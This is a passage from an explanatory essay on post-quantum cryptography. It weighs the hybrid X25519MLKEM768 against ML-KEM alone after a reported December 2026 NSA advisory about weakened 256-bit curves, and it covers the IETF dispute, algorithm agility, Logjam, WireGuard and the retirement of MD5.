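Smart's derivation matters more as a possible common cause of failure. The theorem it relies on also appears in a preprint about the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty protects X25519. If someone made these methods practical, that might weaken both halves of X25519MLKEM768 at once.

### Which lattice breaks X25519 can cover

Aaronson gives three reasons why the quantum lattice attack is not an imminent danger: it needs a quantum computer, it takes enormous resources, and people apparently don't use these lattice schemes on their own. The first two are sound, but the third is weak, because anyone with a quantum computer big enough for the attack could almost certainly break X25519 as well, using Shor's algorithm. X25519 would help only if a future lattice attack needed a smaller quantum computer than Shor's algorithm does.

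X25519 protects against a classical break of ML-KEM, the kind SIKE suffered. To guard against a quantum break, a designer would have to add another post-quantum component based on different mathematics, such as HQC. Both pairings are consistent with the Review Group's advice to combine different mathematical foundations, but they protect against different attackers.

### What officials disclosed in December 2026

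On 2 December, two days after the lattice paper, the NSA announced that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. An accompanying advisory instructed operators to list the algorithms in their systems and look especially for any that were missing from the NSA's two approved lists, CNSA 1.0 and CNSA 2.0. The NSA gave these examples of algorithms to look for:

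- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, when used for key exchange or for the ECDSA signature scheme
- EdDSA, a family of signature schemes that includes Ed25519
- pairing-based cryptography, which uses special elliptic curves
- the older DSA signature scheme and outdated forms of Diffie–Hellman key exchange

P-256, P-384 and P-521 are standard curves named for their size in bits. P-256 is very common in website certificates, and the NSA's wording excludes it without naming it. The agency did not say that any of these algorithms was broken.

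Other official statements added few details. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement NIST posted on 3 December names no algorithm. Soghoian also understands that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret, so outsiders can infer little either way from the silence of leading cryptographers.

The 5 December statement by Anthropic and OpenAI is the most informative. The companies confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries. They said the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. They also ruled out a connection with Anthropic's lattice papers and said the new standards rest on different mathematical principles without these weaknesses. As of that date, no official source had named an affected algorithm or specified the resources an attack would require.

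### Do the warnings concern 256-bit curves?

Within hours of the NSA's advisory, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that P-256 and the curve behind X25519 and Ed25519 are probably either broken or much weaker than experts believed. His main evidence is that the NSA's examples rule out P-256 but not P-384. They also list the signature family that contains Ed25519, and pairing-based systems, most of which use groups of about 256 bits. RSA is absent, and the NSA still accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for root certificates. The NSA also accepted the hybrid X25519MLKEM768, against its earlier advice on hybrids, which Valsorda takes as a sign of great urgency.

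Valsorda expects the attack to run on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without much better quantum computers, and the agencies mentioned no such progress. Their assurance that there is no "immediate and widespread" threat could also mean that an attack is possible now but too expensive for most attackers.

Other specialists think the wording proves much less. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The advisory would therefore have contained the same choices with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm from each broad family, so its omission of Ed25519 does not imply that Ed25519 is insecure. Hurst also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre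 responded by pointing organisations to its existing timetable, which suggests that it saw no public emergency.

int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) summarises a similar objection from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi. The NSA dropped P-256 from its approved suite about ten years ago, so its absence from a list in 2026 is weak evidence of a recent discovery. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, instead suspects that the NSA dropped the curve because it already had an expensive but feasible attack. If so, intelligence agencies may have been able to decrypt selected traffic for a decade. This is speculation, and the NSA could have had other reasons for preferring a larger curve.

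In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the veteran cryptographer Bruce Schneier first read the advisory much as Valsorda did. He later added that a source he considers reliable had told him that P-256 "was broken" and that other things were safe for now. He did not identify the source and had no details. He cautioned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the attack against a real system.

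Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told people to assume that RSA is also at risk. But Wang cites a *Financial Times* report that the discovery does not affect RSA, and the NSA's willingness to keep RSA as a stopgap suggests the same.

Google's response is harder to explain as habitual wording. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Visitors to an affected website will see a full-page warning. A browser maker would not lightly cause that much disruption, and Google singled out P-256. However, it may have acted as a precaution, since it also recommends that replacement certificates comply with CNSA 1.0.

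The companies' remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which replaces key exchanges and signatures but not ciphers such as AES or hash functions such as SHA-256. This would make little sense unless the weaknesses were in the older public-key schemes, mainly RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves. Together with Schneier's source and Google's decision, this makes a weakness in P-256 likely.

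The evidence that X25519 is affected is weaker. A new attack that works on elliptic curves in general would affect both curves, but one that exploits a feature of P-256, such as the prime number that defines it, might not affect X25519. Schneier's source mentioned only P-256, although int08h reports that one anonymous source also named the curve behind X25519.

### How much weaker might the curves be?

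Until now, the best known attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve took about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how long a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need to break one key under various assumptions.

| Steps needed | Time to break one key |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 14 days |
| 2⁶⁴ | 18 seconds |

A cryptographer would call the curve broken in any of the last three rows, but real traffic would be at risk only in the last two. int08h stresses that no public evidence shows which row describes P-256 today.

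By the same arithmetic, P-384 might serve as a stopgap. The best known attack on it takes about 2¹⁹² steps. If a new method halved the exponent for every curve, breaking P-256 would take 2⁶⁴ steps and breaking P-384 would take 2⁹⁶, or about 2,500 years on the same machine. Further improvements to the method could eliminate that margin.

The damage also depends on what else an attacker needs. int08h distinguishes attacks that need many signatures from one device, those that need a huge table computed once in advance, and those that need only the public key.

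An attack that needs signatures would threaten certificates but not recorded key exchanges, because an X25519 exchange produces no signatures. A table computed in advance could be especially damaging, because everyone who uses X25519 shares the same curve. The attacker would do most of the computation once and could then open each recorded session with relatively little more. If an attack needs only the public key but must be repeated in full for each session, the attacker would probably reserve it for the most valuable sessions, even if it took only two weeks.

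### Which recorded sessions ML-KEM still protects

Suppose someone develops a practical attack on X25519 and P-256 that runs on ordinary computers. Whether they can read a recorded web session then depends on which key exchange the session used.

| Recorded session | What still keeps it secret |
|---|---|
| X25519MLKEM768 | ML-KEM |
| Chrome's earlier hybrid of X25519 and Kyber | Kyber |
| The 2019 test of X25519 with a lattice scheme | The lattice scheme |
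| The 2019 test of X25519 with SIKE | Nothing |
| X25519 or P-256 alone | Nothing |

Most older traffic belongs in the last row, because few connections used a hybrid before 2024. Connections between Cloudflare and a website's own server also belong there if they used X25519 alone. An attacker who recorded such a connection can read the page even if the visitor's browser used the hybrid.

For sessions that did use the hybrid, ML-KEM would now be the only protection. Hybrids were designed so that one component would still protect a session if the other failed, although their designers had mostly expected the newer component to fail first, as SIKE did. The lattice attack published two days before the NSA's warning doesn't reduce ML-KEM's protection in practice. But within one week, AI-assisted research had produced bad news about the mathematics of one half of the hybrid and probably of the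 other, so faster research linked two mathematically unrelated risks.

### Why P-256 certificates remain exposed

A server that uses X25519MLKEM768 may still identify itself with a P-256 signature, which the hybrid key exchange does not strengthen. An attacker who can forge that signature and intercept the connection can pose as the website, and the browser then uses ML-KEM to establish a shared secret with the attacker.

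Signature keys are also more valuable targets than X25519 keys. Breaking an X25519 key normally exposes only one session, whereas a certificate's public key is available to anyone who visits the website and stays in use for weeks or months. An attack that takes 14 days would be a slow way to read one session, but it could yield a signature key with a month of use left. If the attack needs many signatures, the attacker could collect them easily, because a web server normally signs something for every new visitor.

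The keys of certificate authorities are even more valuable. Anyone who recovers one can issue a false certificate for any website. A bank could replace its own P-256 key with an RSA key and remain exposed, because browsers would still accept a false certificate in the bank's name from a P-256 authority. As Hurst explains, adding a safe root certificate doesn't protect clients that still trust the old one. A client is protected only when it stops accepting the old key, which Google plans to make Chrome do.

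Browsers have another safeguard, but it may have the same weakness. Chrome accepts a public certificate only if it comes with signed receipts from public logs, which let website owners look for certificates they didn't request. The original standard for these logs lets them sign with either P-256 or RSA. An attacker who could forge P-256 signatures could also forge receipts from any log that uses P-256, and the false certificate would never have to appear in a log.

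## Should the older half of the hybrid be kept?

A server that runs X25519MLKEM768 could drop X25519 and rely on ML-KEM alone. The NSA and parts of the telecoms industry want that option, while many cryptographers think it removes a safeguard that adds little overhead, with almost no benefit in return. For most of the dispute, both sides assumed that X25519 would stay secure until someone built a large quantum computer, but the warnings of December 2026 have put that in doubt.

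### The case for ML-KEM alone

A large quantum computer would break X25519, after which the hybrid would be no more secure than ML-KEM alone. An operator who adopts the hybrid now may have to migrate twice, first to add ML-KEM and later to remove X25519. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes this argument in its white paper on preparing for post-quantum cryptography. The NCSC accepts hybrids as an interim measure, provided the operator can easily move to post-quantum schemes alone later.

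The NSA goes further in CNSA 2.0, its list of algorithms for US national security systems, which allows only ML-KEM-1024, the largest size of ML-KEM, for general key exchange. In the accompanying FAQ, the NSA says it is confident in the algorithm and does not ask for a hybrid for security reasons, although it accepts that product availability or interoperability may require one. It has also argued that security products fail more often through faulty code or configuration than through broken mathematics, so extra complexity adds risk. In slides on the NSA's plans from March 2026, Stern (2026) expected no major revisions to the list during the transition.

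How much dropping the hybrid simplifies a system depends on who else has to connect to it. A public web server that drops the hybrid still needs X25519 for older browsers, so its operator can't delete the code. But on a military network or a phone company's internal network, one organisation controls both ends of every connection and can remove elliptic curves altogether.

Telecoms engineers also have a problem with message size, which John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson described in a discussion reproduced in Salowey (2025), *Re: WG Last Call*, an email to the IETF's TLS working group. Some network equipment drops the hybrid's first message because it doesn't fit in one packet. Mattsson expects some of this equipment to remain in use until 2030–2035, when he would like to stop using elliptic curves alone. ML-KEM-512, the smallest size, has an 800-byte public key and does fit. X25519 with ML-KEM-512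 would fit too, at 832 bytes, but OpenSSL's long-term release supports only ML-KEM-512 by itself, and the pairing would take years to reach the equipment he cares about.

Certification is a weaker argument for dropping the older half than it used to be. NIST's final transition plan deprecates elliptic curves and RSA after 2030, but Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that the plan also confirms a route to certification for hybrid key exchange. A supplier can therefore certify a hybrid without waiting for X25519 to be approved. The argument still applies to suppliers whose customers must buy exactly what CNSA 2.0 prescribes.

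### The case for keeping X25519

Kyber's designers recommend combining it, now standardized as ML-KEM, with an established scheme such as elliptic-curve cryptography. According to Sardar, one of them recently confirmed that he still holds this view. In a formal analysis of TLS, Kobeissi found no flaw in how ML-KEM fits into the protocol, but also found that a connection using ML-KEM alone loses its confidentiality and part of its authentication if an attacker obtains the ML-KEM secret.

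It is harder to say how likely ML-KEM is to fail. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, disputes a defence of ML-KEM posted on 29 June. The defence's writer argued that no known attack benefited from the lattices' structure at the sizes in use. The writer added that the underlying problem has a worst-case reduction, meaning that anyone who could solve random examples of it could also solve the hardest ones, and that RSA and elliptic curves had nothing similar.

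The first claim still holds at real sizes, even after Anthropic's attack of November. The second claim is less reassuring than it appears. A worst-case reduction proves only that random examples are as hard as the hardest ones, and they could all be easy. Elliptic curves also have such a reduction. To find *a* from *aG*, an attacker can add *rG* for a random *r*, solve the resulting random example, and subtract *r*. Random keys on any given curve are therefore as hard to break as the hardest ones. If the reports about P-256 are right, it was broken despite having this property.

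Implementation bugs are a more immediate worry than mathematical breaks. *PQSRC highlights* (Bernstein, 2024) gives the example of KyberSlash, a pair of flaws found in Kyber's reference code in December 2023. Some compilers turned a step involving secret data into a division instruction, which takes longer for some numbers than for others. Researchers showed that an attacker could use either flaw to recover the private key by timing the program. Such attacks usually need many measurements of the same key, so they threaten a device with a long-lived key more than a browser that generates a new key for each connection.

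Bernstein has recommended pairing elliptic curves with post-quantum schemes since 2016, and in his cr.yp.to blog post *Bugs happen* (2026) he calls using post-quantum schemes alone an inexcusable security disaster. For signatures, Bernstein (2026) estimates that a quarter of ML-DSA libraries will have severe vulnerabilities when first released, and that using ML-DSA alone would leave about ten times as many breakable keys as a hybrid for at least five years. These forecasts don't transfer directly to ML-KEM, which major browsers have used at enormous scale since 2024. They seem more relevant to a new ML-KEM implementation in, say, an industrial controller.

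The two halves also tend to have different kinds of bugs. Steinbach, Rønne and Großschädl found in *Hard-to-Find Bugs in a Post-Quantum Age* that carry bugs, which are errors in carrying digits during arithmetic on large numbers, are common in older cryptography but almost absent from post-quantum code. Post-quantum code has other subtle defects that ordinary tests miss. These differences make it less likely that the same programming mistake will defeat both X25519 and ML-KEM.

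Opponents of using ML-KEM alone, such as Lee (2026) in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, also stress how little overhead X25519 adds. Sardar found that people often cited overhead as a reason to drop X25519 but had not supplied a supporting analysis. The second migration, which removes X25519, also does not have to be urgent, because an operator who delays it only keeps sending 32 unnecessary bytes, whereas a delay in adding ML-KEM exposes recorded traffic.

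### What national agencies require

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommends in its technical guideline TR-02102-1 using post-quantum key exchange only together with an established scheme. It recommends ML-KEM and two designs that are more conservative, FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists the same three schemes, also in hybrid mode, as the Dutch recommendation for TLS.

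France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, set out a timetable in 2022 and confirmed it in 2023. It wants hybrids used throughout the 2020s so that adopting a post-quantum scheme doesn't make anyone less secure against ordinary computers. After 2030, it would let products use post-quantum schemes alone. ANSSI and BSI already allow this for signatures based only on hash functions, because cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades.

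The disagreement is therefore mainly about timing. Britain and France both expect hybrids to be temporary, but France wants several more years of experience with the new schemes first. American policy isn't uniform either. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) sets out which systems civilian agencies should replace first, without distinguishing between post-quantum and hybrid cryptography.

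### The fight at the IETF

The IETF doesn't need to approve an algorithm before people can use it. Software such as OpenSSL already supported ML-KEM alone in TLS, and the numbers that identify this option in the protocol had been available for some time. The dispute was over whether the IETF should publish a specification for using ML-KEM this way.

The TLS working group adopted a draft in April 2025. IETF groups decide by rough consensus, which means the chairs judge whether the group has dealt with the objections, rather than count votes. Bernstein appealed the adoption, and an IETF director sided with the chairs.

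The working group then held three last calls, in which participants say whether a draft is ready for publication. After the first ended in November 2025, the co-chair Joseph Salowey announced that there was no consensus. The largest group wanted to publish the draft unchanged, a significant number wanted changes, and a small but vocal group didn't want it published. Salowey asked for text acknowledging the reasons to prefer a hybrid. A second call in February 2026 didn't settle the disagreement.

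The third call ran from 24 June to 8 July. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argued for publication, saying that people who choose ML-KEM alone need a stable description of how to use it. The cryptographer Tanja Lange answered this kind of argument by saying that readers would take any published specification as an endorsement. In his reply to the third call, Bernstein (2026) also complained about how the chairs had declared consensus on a related draft for ML-DSA.

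On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked for the numbers and the method behind that figure. Salowey answered that the emails were public and that the chairs would release no further analysis. Ivezic thinks the decision to publish was defensible, but that the chairs should have explained the fraction once they had cited it. That seems right, since outsiders can't check whom the chairs counted as experts.

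Ivezic also records three rulings on Bernstein's appeals. The IESG answered one in October 2025. The Internet Architecture Board, which hears appeals against the IESG, answered another in January 2026 and rejected a third on 30 June. In its *Last Call* (2026), the IESG then invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August. By October the draft was in the queue for final editing, and was still waiting for an editor in early November.

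*ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) describes the version in that queue. It is an informational document, not a standard, and it marks all three sizes of ML-KEM "N" in the official registry, which means the IETF takes no position on their suitability. It also acknowledges that a hybrid stays secure if either component does. X25519MLKEM768 is on the standards track, and Ivezic reports that it is marked "Y", for recommended. A buyer who checks only whether a published specification exists would miss this difference.

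Bernstein's account is much harsher. By August 2026, his series on the process on the cr.yp.to blog had reached *NSA and IETF, part 9*. In the first part, in October 2025, he asked whether an attacker could buy the standardisation of weakened cryptography, and in a later one he alleged "corruption". The NSA's purchasing rules do create demand for ML-KEM alone. But standards bodies for mobile networks and Wi-Fi also asked for a stable specification, and the NSA requires ML-KEM for the systems it is supposed to protect, which would be a strange choice if it knew of a weakness that a rival could find.

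However, the suspicion has a historical basis. In the 2000s the NSA promoted Dual EC, a random number generator that probably contained a backdoor only the NSA could use. The NSA's support for ML-KEM in American systems doesn't rule out a similar secret advantage. There is no evidence of such an advantage, and the public arguments about bugs and untested mathematics don't depend on one existing.

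### What the NSA's December advisory changed

The 2 December advisory tells operators who need a hybrid key exchange to configure it according to RFC 10024. Valsorda reads this as a hasty reversal and suspects that the NSA had opposed hybrids mostly to keep things simple.

The change may be smaller than that. The NSA had already allowed hybrids where products or interoperability required them, and the new sentence applies only to those "needing" one. It also cites a document, RFC 10024, rather than a specific algorithm. In that document, Kwiatkowski and colleagues specify three pairings: X25519 with ML-KEM-768, P-256 with ML-KEM-768, and P-384 with ML-KEM-1024. Only the last takes both components from the NSA's approved lists.

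A supplier to a national security system would therefore be unwise to read the advisory as permission to use X25519. For everyone else, Valsorda's reading is more plausible, because the advisory mostly refers to post-quantum cryptography in general and mentions in a footnote that CNSA 2.0 is specific to national security systems.

Britain's position has changed less. Hurst reports that the NCSC still wants the most important migrations finished by 1 January 2031. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations with sensitive data to speed up and recommended a measured approach for most others (quoted in Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

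### If 256-bit curves prove weak

The argument that X25519 won't last is stronger if ordinary computers can also break it. In the extreme case, where breaking a key takes almost no effort, the hybrid is only as secure as ML-KEM alone. The NSA would then have been right that the curve adds nothing, though for a reason it didn't give publicly.

A curve can be much weaker than expected and still be useful. Suppose a bug lets anyone recover the ML-KEM secrets from a million recorded sessions. An attacker can read all of them at once if they used ML-KEM alone, but has to break X25519 for each session as well if they used the hybrid. The table shows how long that would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second.

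| Steps to break one X25519 key | A million keys, each attacked from scratch | A million keys, with shared work |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 billion years | 40 million years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 38,000 years | 38 years |
| 2⁶⁴ | 7 months | 5 hours |

The last column assumes that work on one key helps with others on the same curve. This is true of the best older attacks, in which breaking a million keys takes only about a thousand times as much work as breaking one. Nobody outside a small group knows whether it is true of the new attack. Even if breaking a key took 2⁸⁰ steps, a well-funded agency could read the few sessions it cared about most, spending two weeks on each. But it couldn't read every session, and a criminal who knew only about the ML-KEM bug couldn't read any.

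Simplicity is no stronger a reason to drop the older half than before. Removing a weakened X25519 from the hybrid would save 32 bytes but require testing and deployment when engineers have more urgent work, such as replacing certificates. Valsorda believes 256-bit curves are probably broken or badly weakened, yet he tells operators to move to X25519MLKEM768 immediately. He wants to get ML-KEM into use quickly, and this is the version that most software supports.

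The bug argument loses some of its force, because it relied on X25519 as a dependable backup. The German and French agencies' reasoning is less affected, because they want an established scheme alongside the new one but don't depend on it being X25519. If 256-bit curves fail, the natural conclusion is to pair ML-KEM with a better scheme than X25519.

### Choosing a different partner

P-384 is the easiest replacement because RFC 10024 already pairs it with ML-KEM-1024. Each side's key share grows to 1,665 bytes, but only 97 of them come from the curve. The pairing also strengthens the ML-KEM half, since the known quantum attack on structured lattices gets harder as the rank rises, and ML-KEM-1024 has the highest rank of the three ML-KEM sizes.

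The safety of P-384 depends on an attack that nobody has published. If the attack becomes impractical on larger curves, P-384 would restore a backup against bugs and against a break of ML-KEM by ordinary computers. If the attack exploits something common to all elliptic curves, P-384 may only delay a break. A large quantum computer would break P-384 in either case.

A second post-quantum scheme would remove that last weakness, but the alternatives are larger. The table gives approximate sizes for the smallest standard version of each.

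| Partner | Public key | Would it help against a bug in ML-KEM? | Would it help against a quantum attack on structured lattices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 bytes | Only as far as the weakened curve still slows an attacker | No |
| P-384 | 97 bytes | Yes, if the new attack doesn't reach it | No |
| HQC | 2,200 bytes | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| FrodoKEM | 9,600 bytes | Yes | Yes, if the attack depends on the structure |
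| Classic McEliece | 261,000 bytes | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

HQC is more practical for the web than FrodoKEM or Classic McEliece, although its ciphertext adds about 4,400 bytes to the server's reply. Its error-correcting codes have a repeating structure that keeps the keys small, but researchers may now examine structure of every kind more closely. FrodoKEM's lattices lack the structure that Anthropic's attack exploits, but a general advance against lattices could break both FrodoKEM and ML-KEM. Classic McEliece relies on a design from 1978 that has held up better than almost anything else in public-key cryptography. Its public key is far too large to send with every web connection, but two devices that communicate for years could exchange keys once and store them.

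Replacing X25519 with HQC would also pair one young implementation with another. Bugs in both ML-KEM and HQC seem more likely than bugs in both ML-KEM and mature X25519 code. Using all three would avoid this trade-off, and X25519 is so small that keeping it would add almost nothing to the message size. Some participants in the IETF debate asked why hybrids should stop at two components. For secrets that must last for decades, the only good reasons seem to be the lack of a standard and the size of the messages. For ordinary web traffic, X25519MLKEM768 remains the sensible default until P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 or a hybrid with HQC is as widely supported.

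## How does a running system change its algorithms, and how long does it take?

Moving a certificate off P-256, or pairing ML-KEM with something better than X25519, means changing software and hardware that people already rely on. Russ Housley's *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility* (RFC 7696, IETF, 2015) explains how to design protocols that allow such changes. The NIST guide by Barker and colleagues, to which Housley also contributed, extends the advice to programs, hardware and whole organisations, and was last updated in June 2026.

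### The steps of a replacement

An operator first needs an inventory of every place that uses the old algorithm. Existing records often lack the necessary detail. Certificate authorities disclose their certificates to browser makers through a shared database, for example, but it doesn't list key types. For *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) had to download the certificates and examine their keys to count the authorities that use P-256. The White House memorandum on migration tells US agencies to automate the inventory where they can, and to collect the results in a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the algorithms in each piece of hardware and software.

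The protocol also needs a way to identify the new algorithm. TLS gives each key exchange its own number, so designers could add X25519MLKEM768 by assigning it a new one. If a protocol has no identifiers, its designers have to publish a new version to change an algorithm, which according to Barker and colleagues usually takes a standards body considerable effort. An identifier can stand for one algorithm or for a whole suite. With four key exchanges, four signature schemes and three ciphers, a designer needs 11 identifiers for the individual algorithms, but 48 to cover every suite. The advantage of suites is that each combination can be checked in advance.

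An identifier can also specify too little. In TLS 1.2, the identifiers for Diffie–Hellman key exchange didn't specify a key length. This made it easy to move to longer keys, but a client had to agree to Diffie–Hellman before it received the server's key and could check its strength.

During negotiation, the two sides choose the best option they both support. Standards bodies usually make at least one set of algorithms mandatory so that any two programs can connect. They should introduce its successor well before the old set fails. S/MIME, a standard for encrypted email, added AES in 2004 and made it mandatory in 2010. S/MIME programs can share which algorithms they support, so a sender can see when every recipient supports a new one.

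The replacement has to work in the real system before anyone urgently needs it. Well-designed programs leave cryptography to a separate library, and a configuration file determines which algorithm the library uses. An administrator can then switch algorithms without waiting for a new version of the program. Tests have to include real traffic, because a new algorithm can fail in equipment that the operator doesn't control. Hybrid messages, for example, failed in firewalls that dropped split packets.

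A key belongs to a particular algorithm, so a new algorithm requires new keys. This is easy for key exchange, because software normally generates fresh keys for each connection. New signature keys take longer, because verifiers have to be set up to trust them. A new root certificate has to reach every browser, phone and server that will depend on it. The root's owner then certifies issuing authorities, which issue new certificates to websites.

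### Why removal decides whether signatures are safe

The last step is to remove the old algorithm. For encryption, this mainly means no longer using it for new messages. An administrator can forbid encryption with Triple DES, a retired cipher, and still allow decryption so that staff can open old files. For signatures, verifiers have to stop accepting the old algorithm, because an attacker who has recovered a private P-256 key can sign anything with it, even if its owner stopped using P-256 years ago.

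Suppose a software company has ten million customers, and all their computers accept updates signed with its P-256 key. The company sends out a new ML-DSA key and signs every later update with it. An attacker who can forge P-256 signatures can still send a false update to every computer that accepts the old key, so each computer becomes safe from this attacker only when it rejects that key. In key exchange, by contrast, a connection that moves to X25519MLKEM768 gains protection at once, even if the server still uses X25519 with other visitors.

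Removal is also the step people are most inclined to postpone. Barker and colleagues explain that server administrators worry about cutting off someone who can't use anything newer, and that nobody ever knows exactly who still depends on an algorithm. Certificate authorities make the problem worse because their certificates may be meant to last decades. A client that rejects an authority's algorithm also rejects every certificate the authority has issued with it.

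Ending such a stalemate can take outside pressure. Browsers supported the weak cipher RC4 until the engineer Andrei Popov led an effort to stop its use. Browser makers can also apply pressure by displaying a warning on sites that still use an old algorithm. Those sites then lose visitors until their operators remove it.

### Logjam

An algorithm that nobody uses can still be dangerous if software accepts it. In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell abroad, so early versions of TLS included deliberately weak "export" options. One was Diffie–Hellman key exchange with a 512-bit prime. Diffie–Hellman works like X25519, but uses multiplication modulo a large prime instead of an elliptic curve, and a short prime makes it easy to break.

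The United States relaxed its rules around 2000. Many servers still supported the export options in 2015, when David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues described the Logjam attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. The attacker controls part of the network between a browser and a server that use TLS 1.2 or earlier:

1. The browser offers ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The attacker changes this to export Diffie–Hellman and passes it on.
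2. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and its public value, and signs both. The attacker changes the name of the chosen option back to ordinary Diffie–Hellman.
3. The browser finds that the signature is valid and accepts the short prime, because ordinary Diffie–Hellman has no fixed key length.
4. The attacker computes the server's secret from its public value, derives the session's keys and completes the handshake in the server's place.

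The attack works because the server's signature covers the prime and the public value, but not the name of the option. At the end of the TLS 1.2 handshake, each side also sends a code computed from all the earlier messages and the session's secret. This code would normally reveal that someone had altered the negotiation, but an attacker who has broken the key exchange knows the secret and can compute the right code. The integrity of the negotiation therefore depends on the weakest key exchange that an attacker can make the two sides accept.

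The attacker has to finish step 4 while the browser is waiting. Most of the work in breaking Diffie–Hellman depends only on the prime, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computation on a single prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. They could attack 7 per cent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites.

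Modern browsers were vulnerable to Logjam even though they no longer offered the export options, because they still accepted short primes in ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchanges. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes. To remove an algorithm properly, developers have to make the software refuse the weak parameters as well as stop offering them.

### How TLS 1.3 protects the choice

In TLS 1.3, the server signs a hash of the handshake so far, including the browser's offer and the server's choice. If an attacker alters the offer as in step 1 of Logjam, the server signs a hash of the altered message. The browser checks the signature against the message it sent and ends the connection because they don't match. To succeed, the attacker must now forge the server's signature as well as break the key exchange. TLS 1.3 also removed the export options and all Diffie–Hellman primes shorter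 than 2,048 bits.

An attacker might instead try to make both sides fall back to TLS 1.2, where the signature covers less. To prevent this, a TLS 1.3 server that receives a request for TLS 1.2 puts a fixed eight-byte marker in the random value it sends to the browser. The TLS 1.2 signature covers that random value, so the attacker can't remove the marker without invalidating the signature. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 ends the connection when it finds the marker. The defence fails if both sides still accept an old form of RSA key exchange in which the server signs nothing during the handshake.

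A signed negotiation is only as trustworthy as its signature. If a browser accepts P-256 signatures, an attacker who can forge them can also conceal changes to the list of algorithms the browser offers. Barker and colleagues therefore advise designers to make the negotiation's protection at least as strong as any algorithm the protocol may later negotiate.

Even a well-protected negotiation has drawbacks. Developers tend to test rarely used options less thoroughly, so bugs can survive in them for years. Administrators have to decide which options are acceptable and keep that list up to date. Barker and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check which options people use and delete the rest.

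### One fixed suite instead of a choice

WireGuard, a protocol for private connections between computers, uses one fixed set of algorithms instead of letting the computers negotiate which to use. Jason Donenfeld described the design in *WireGuard* (2017). The set includes Curve25519 (the curve behind X25519) for key exchange, ChaCha20-Poly1305 for encryption and BLAKE2s for hashing. If one of them fails, the developers have to publish a new version of the protocol with a different set, and every user has to upgrade. The fixed set prevents an attacker from tricking two computers into using a weaker algorithm. Leaving out negotiation also helped Donenfeld keep the original Linux version under 4,000 lines of code, short enough for one person to review.

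A fixed suite makes removal automatic, since a computer that runs only the new version can't use the old algorithms. But both ends of a connection have to change together. An administrator who manages 200 laptops might do this in a weekend, but the web has millions of servers with independent owners, and an abrupt change would cut off everyone who hadn't upgraded.

In practice, many networks would run the old and new versions side by side for a time. An attacker who blocked the new version could then force computers back to the old one. This brings back the risk of a downgrade, but only the choice between versions needs protecting, and the administrator can set a date for turning off the old one.

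WireGuard also relies on Curve25519 to prove who is at each end, so a practical attack on 256-bit curves would expose recorded traffic and allow impersonation. Users can reduce both risks with an optional 256-bit secret that the two computers share in advance, because an attacker would need it to derive the session's keys. But someone has to distribute these secrets safely, and 20 offices that all connect to each other would need 190 of them, one for each pair.

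TLS 1.3 reduced the number of cipher suites without fixing a single one. TLS 1.2 had accumulated hundreds, while the TLS 1.3 standard defined only five, each specifying a cipher and a hash function, and made the key exchange and signature separate choices. A short list with signed negotiation seems better for systems with many independent operators. If one organisation controls every device, a fixed suite is simpler and removes a class of attacks, but the organisation should have the next version ready before it needs it.

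### How long MD5 took to disappear

Ron Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found collisions in its main building block, and cryptographers began advising developers to replace it in signatures. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions in the full function in 2004.

Those first collisions were between messages that differed in only a few places, which limited their use to a forger. By 2007, Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger could take any two documents and add data to each until the digests matched. This made it possible to forge a certificate.

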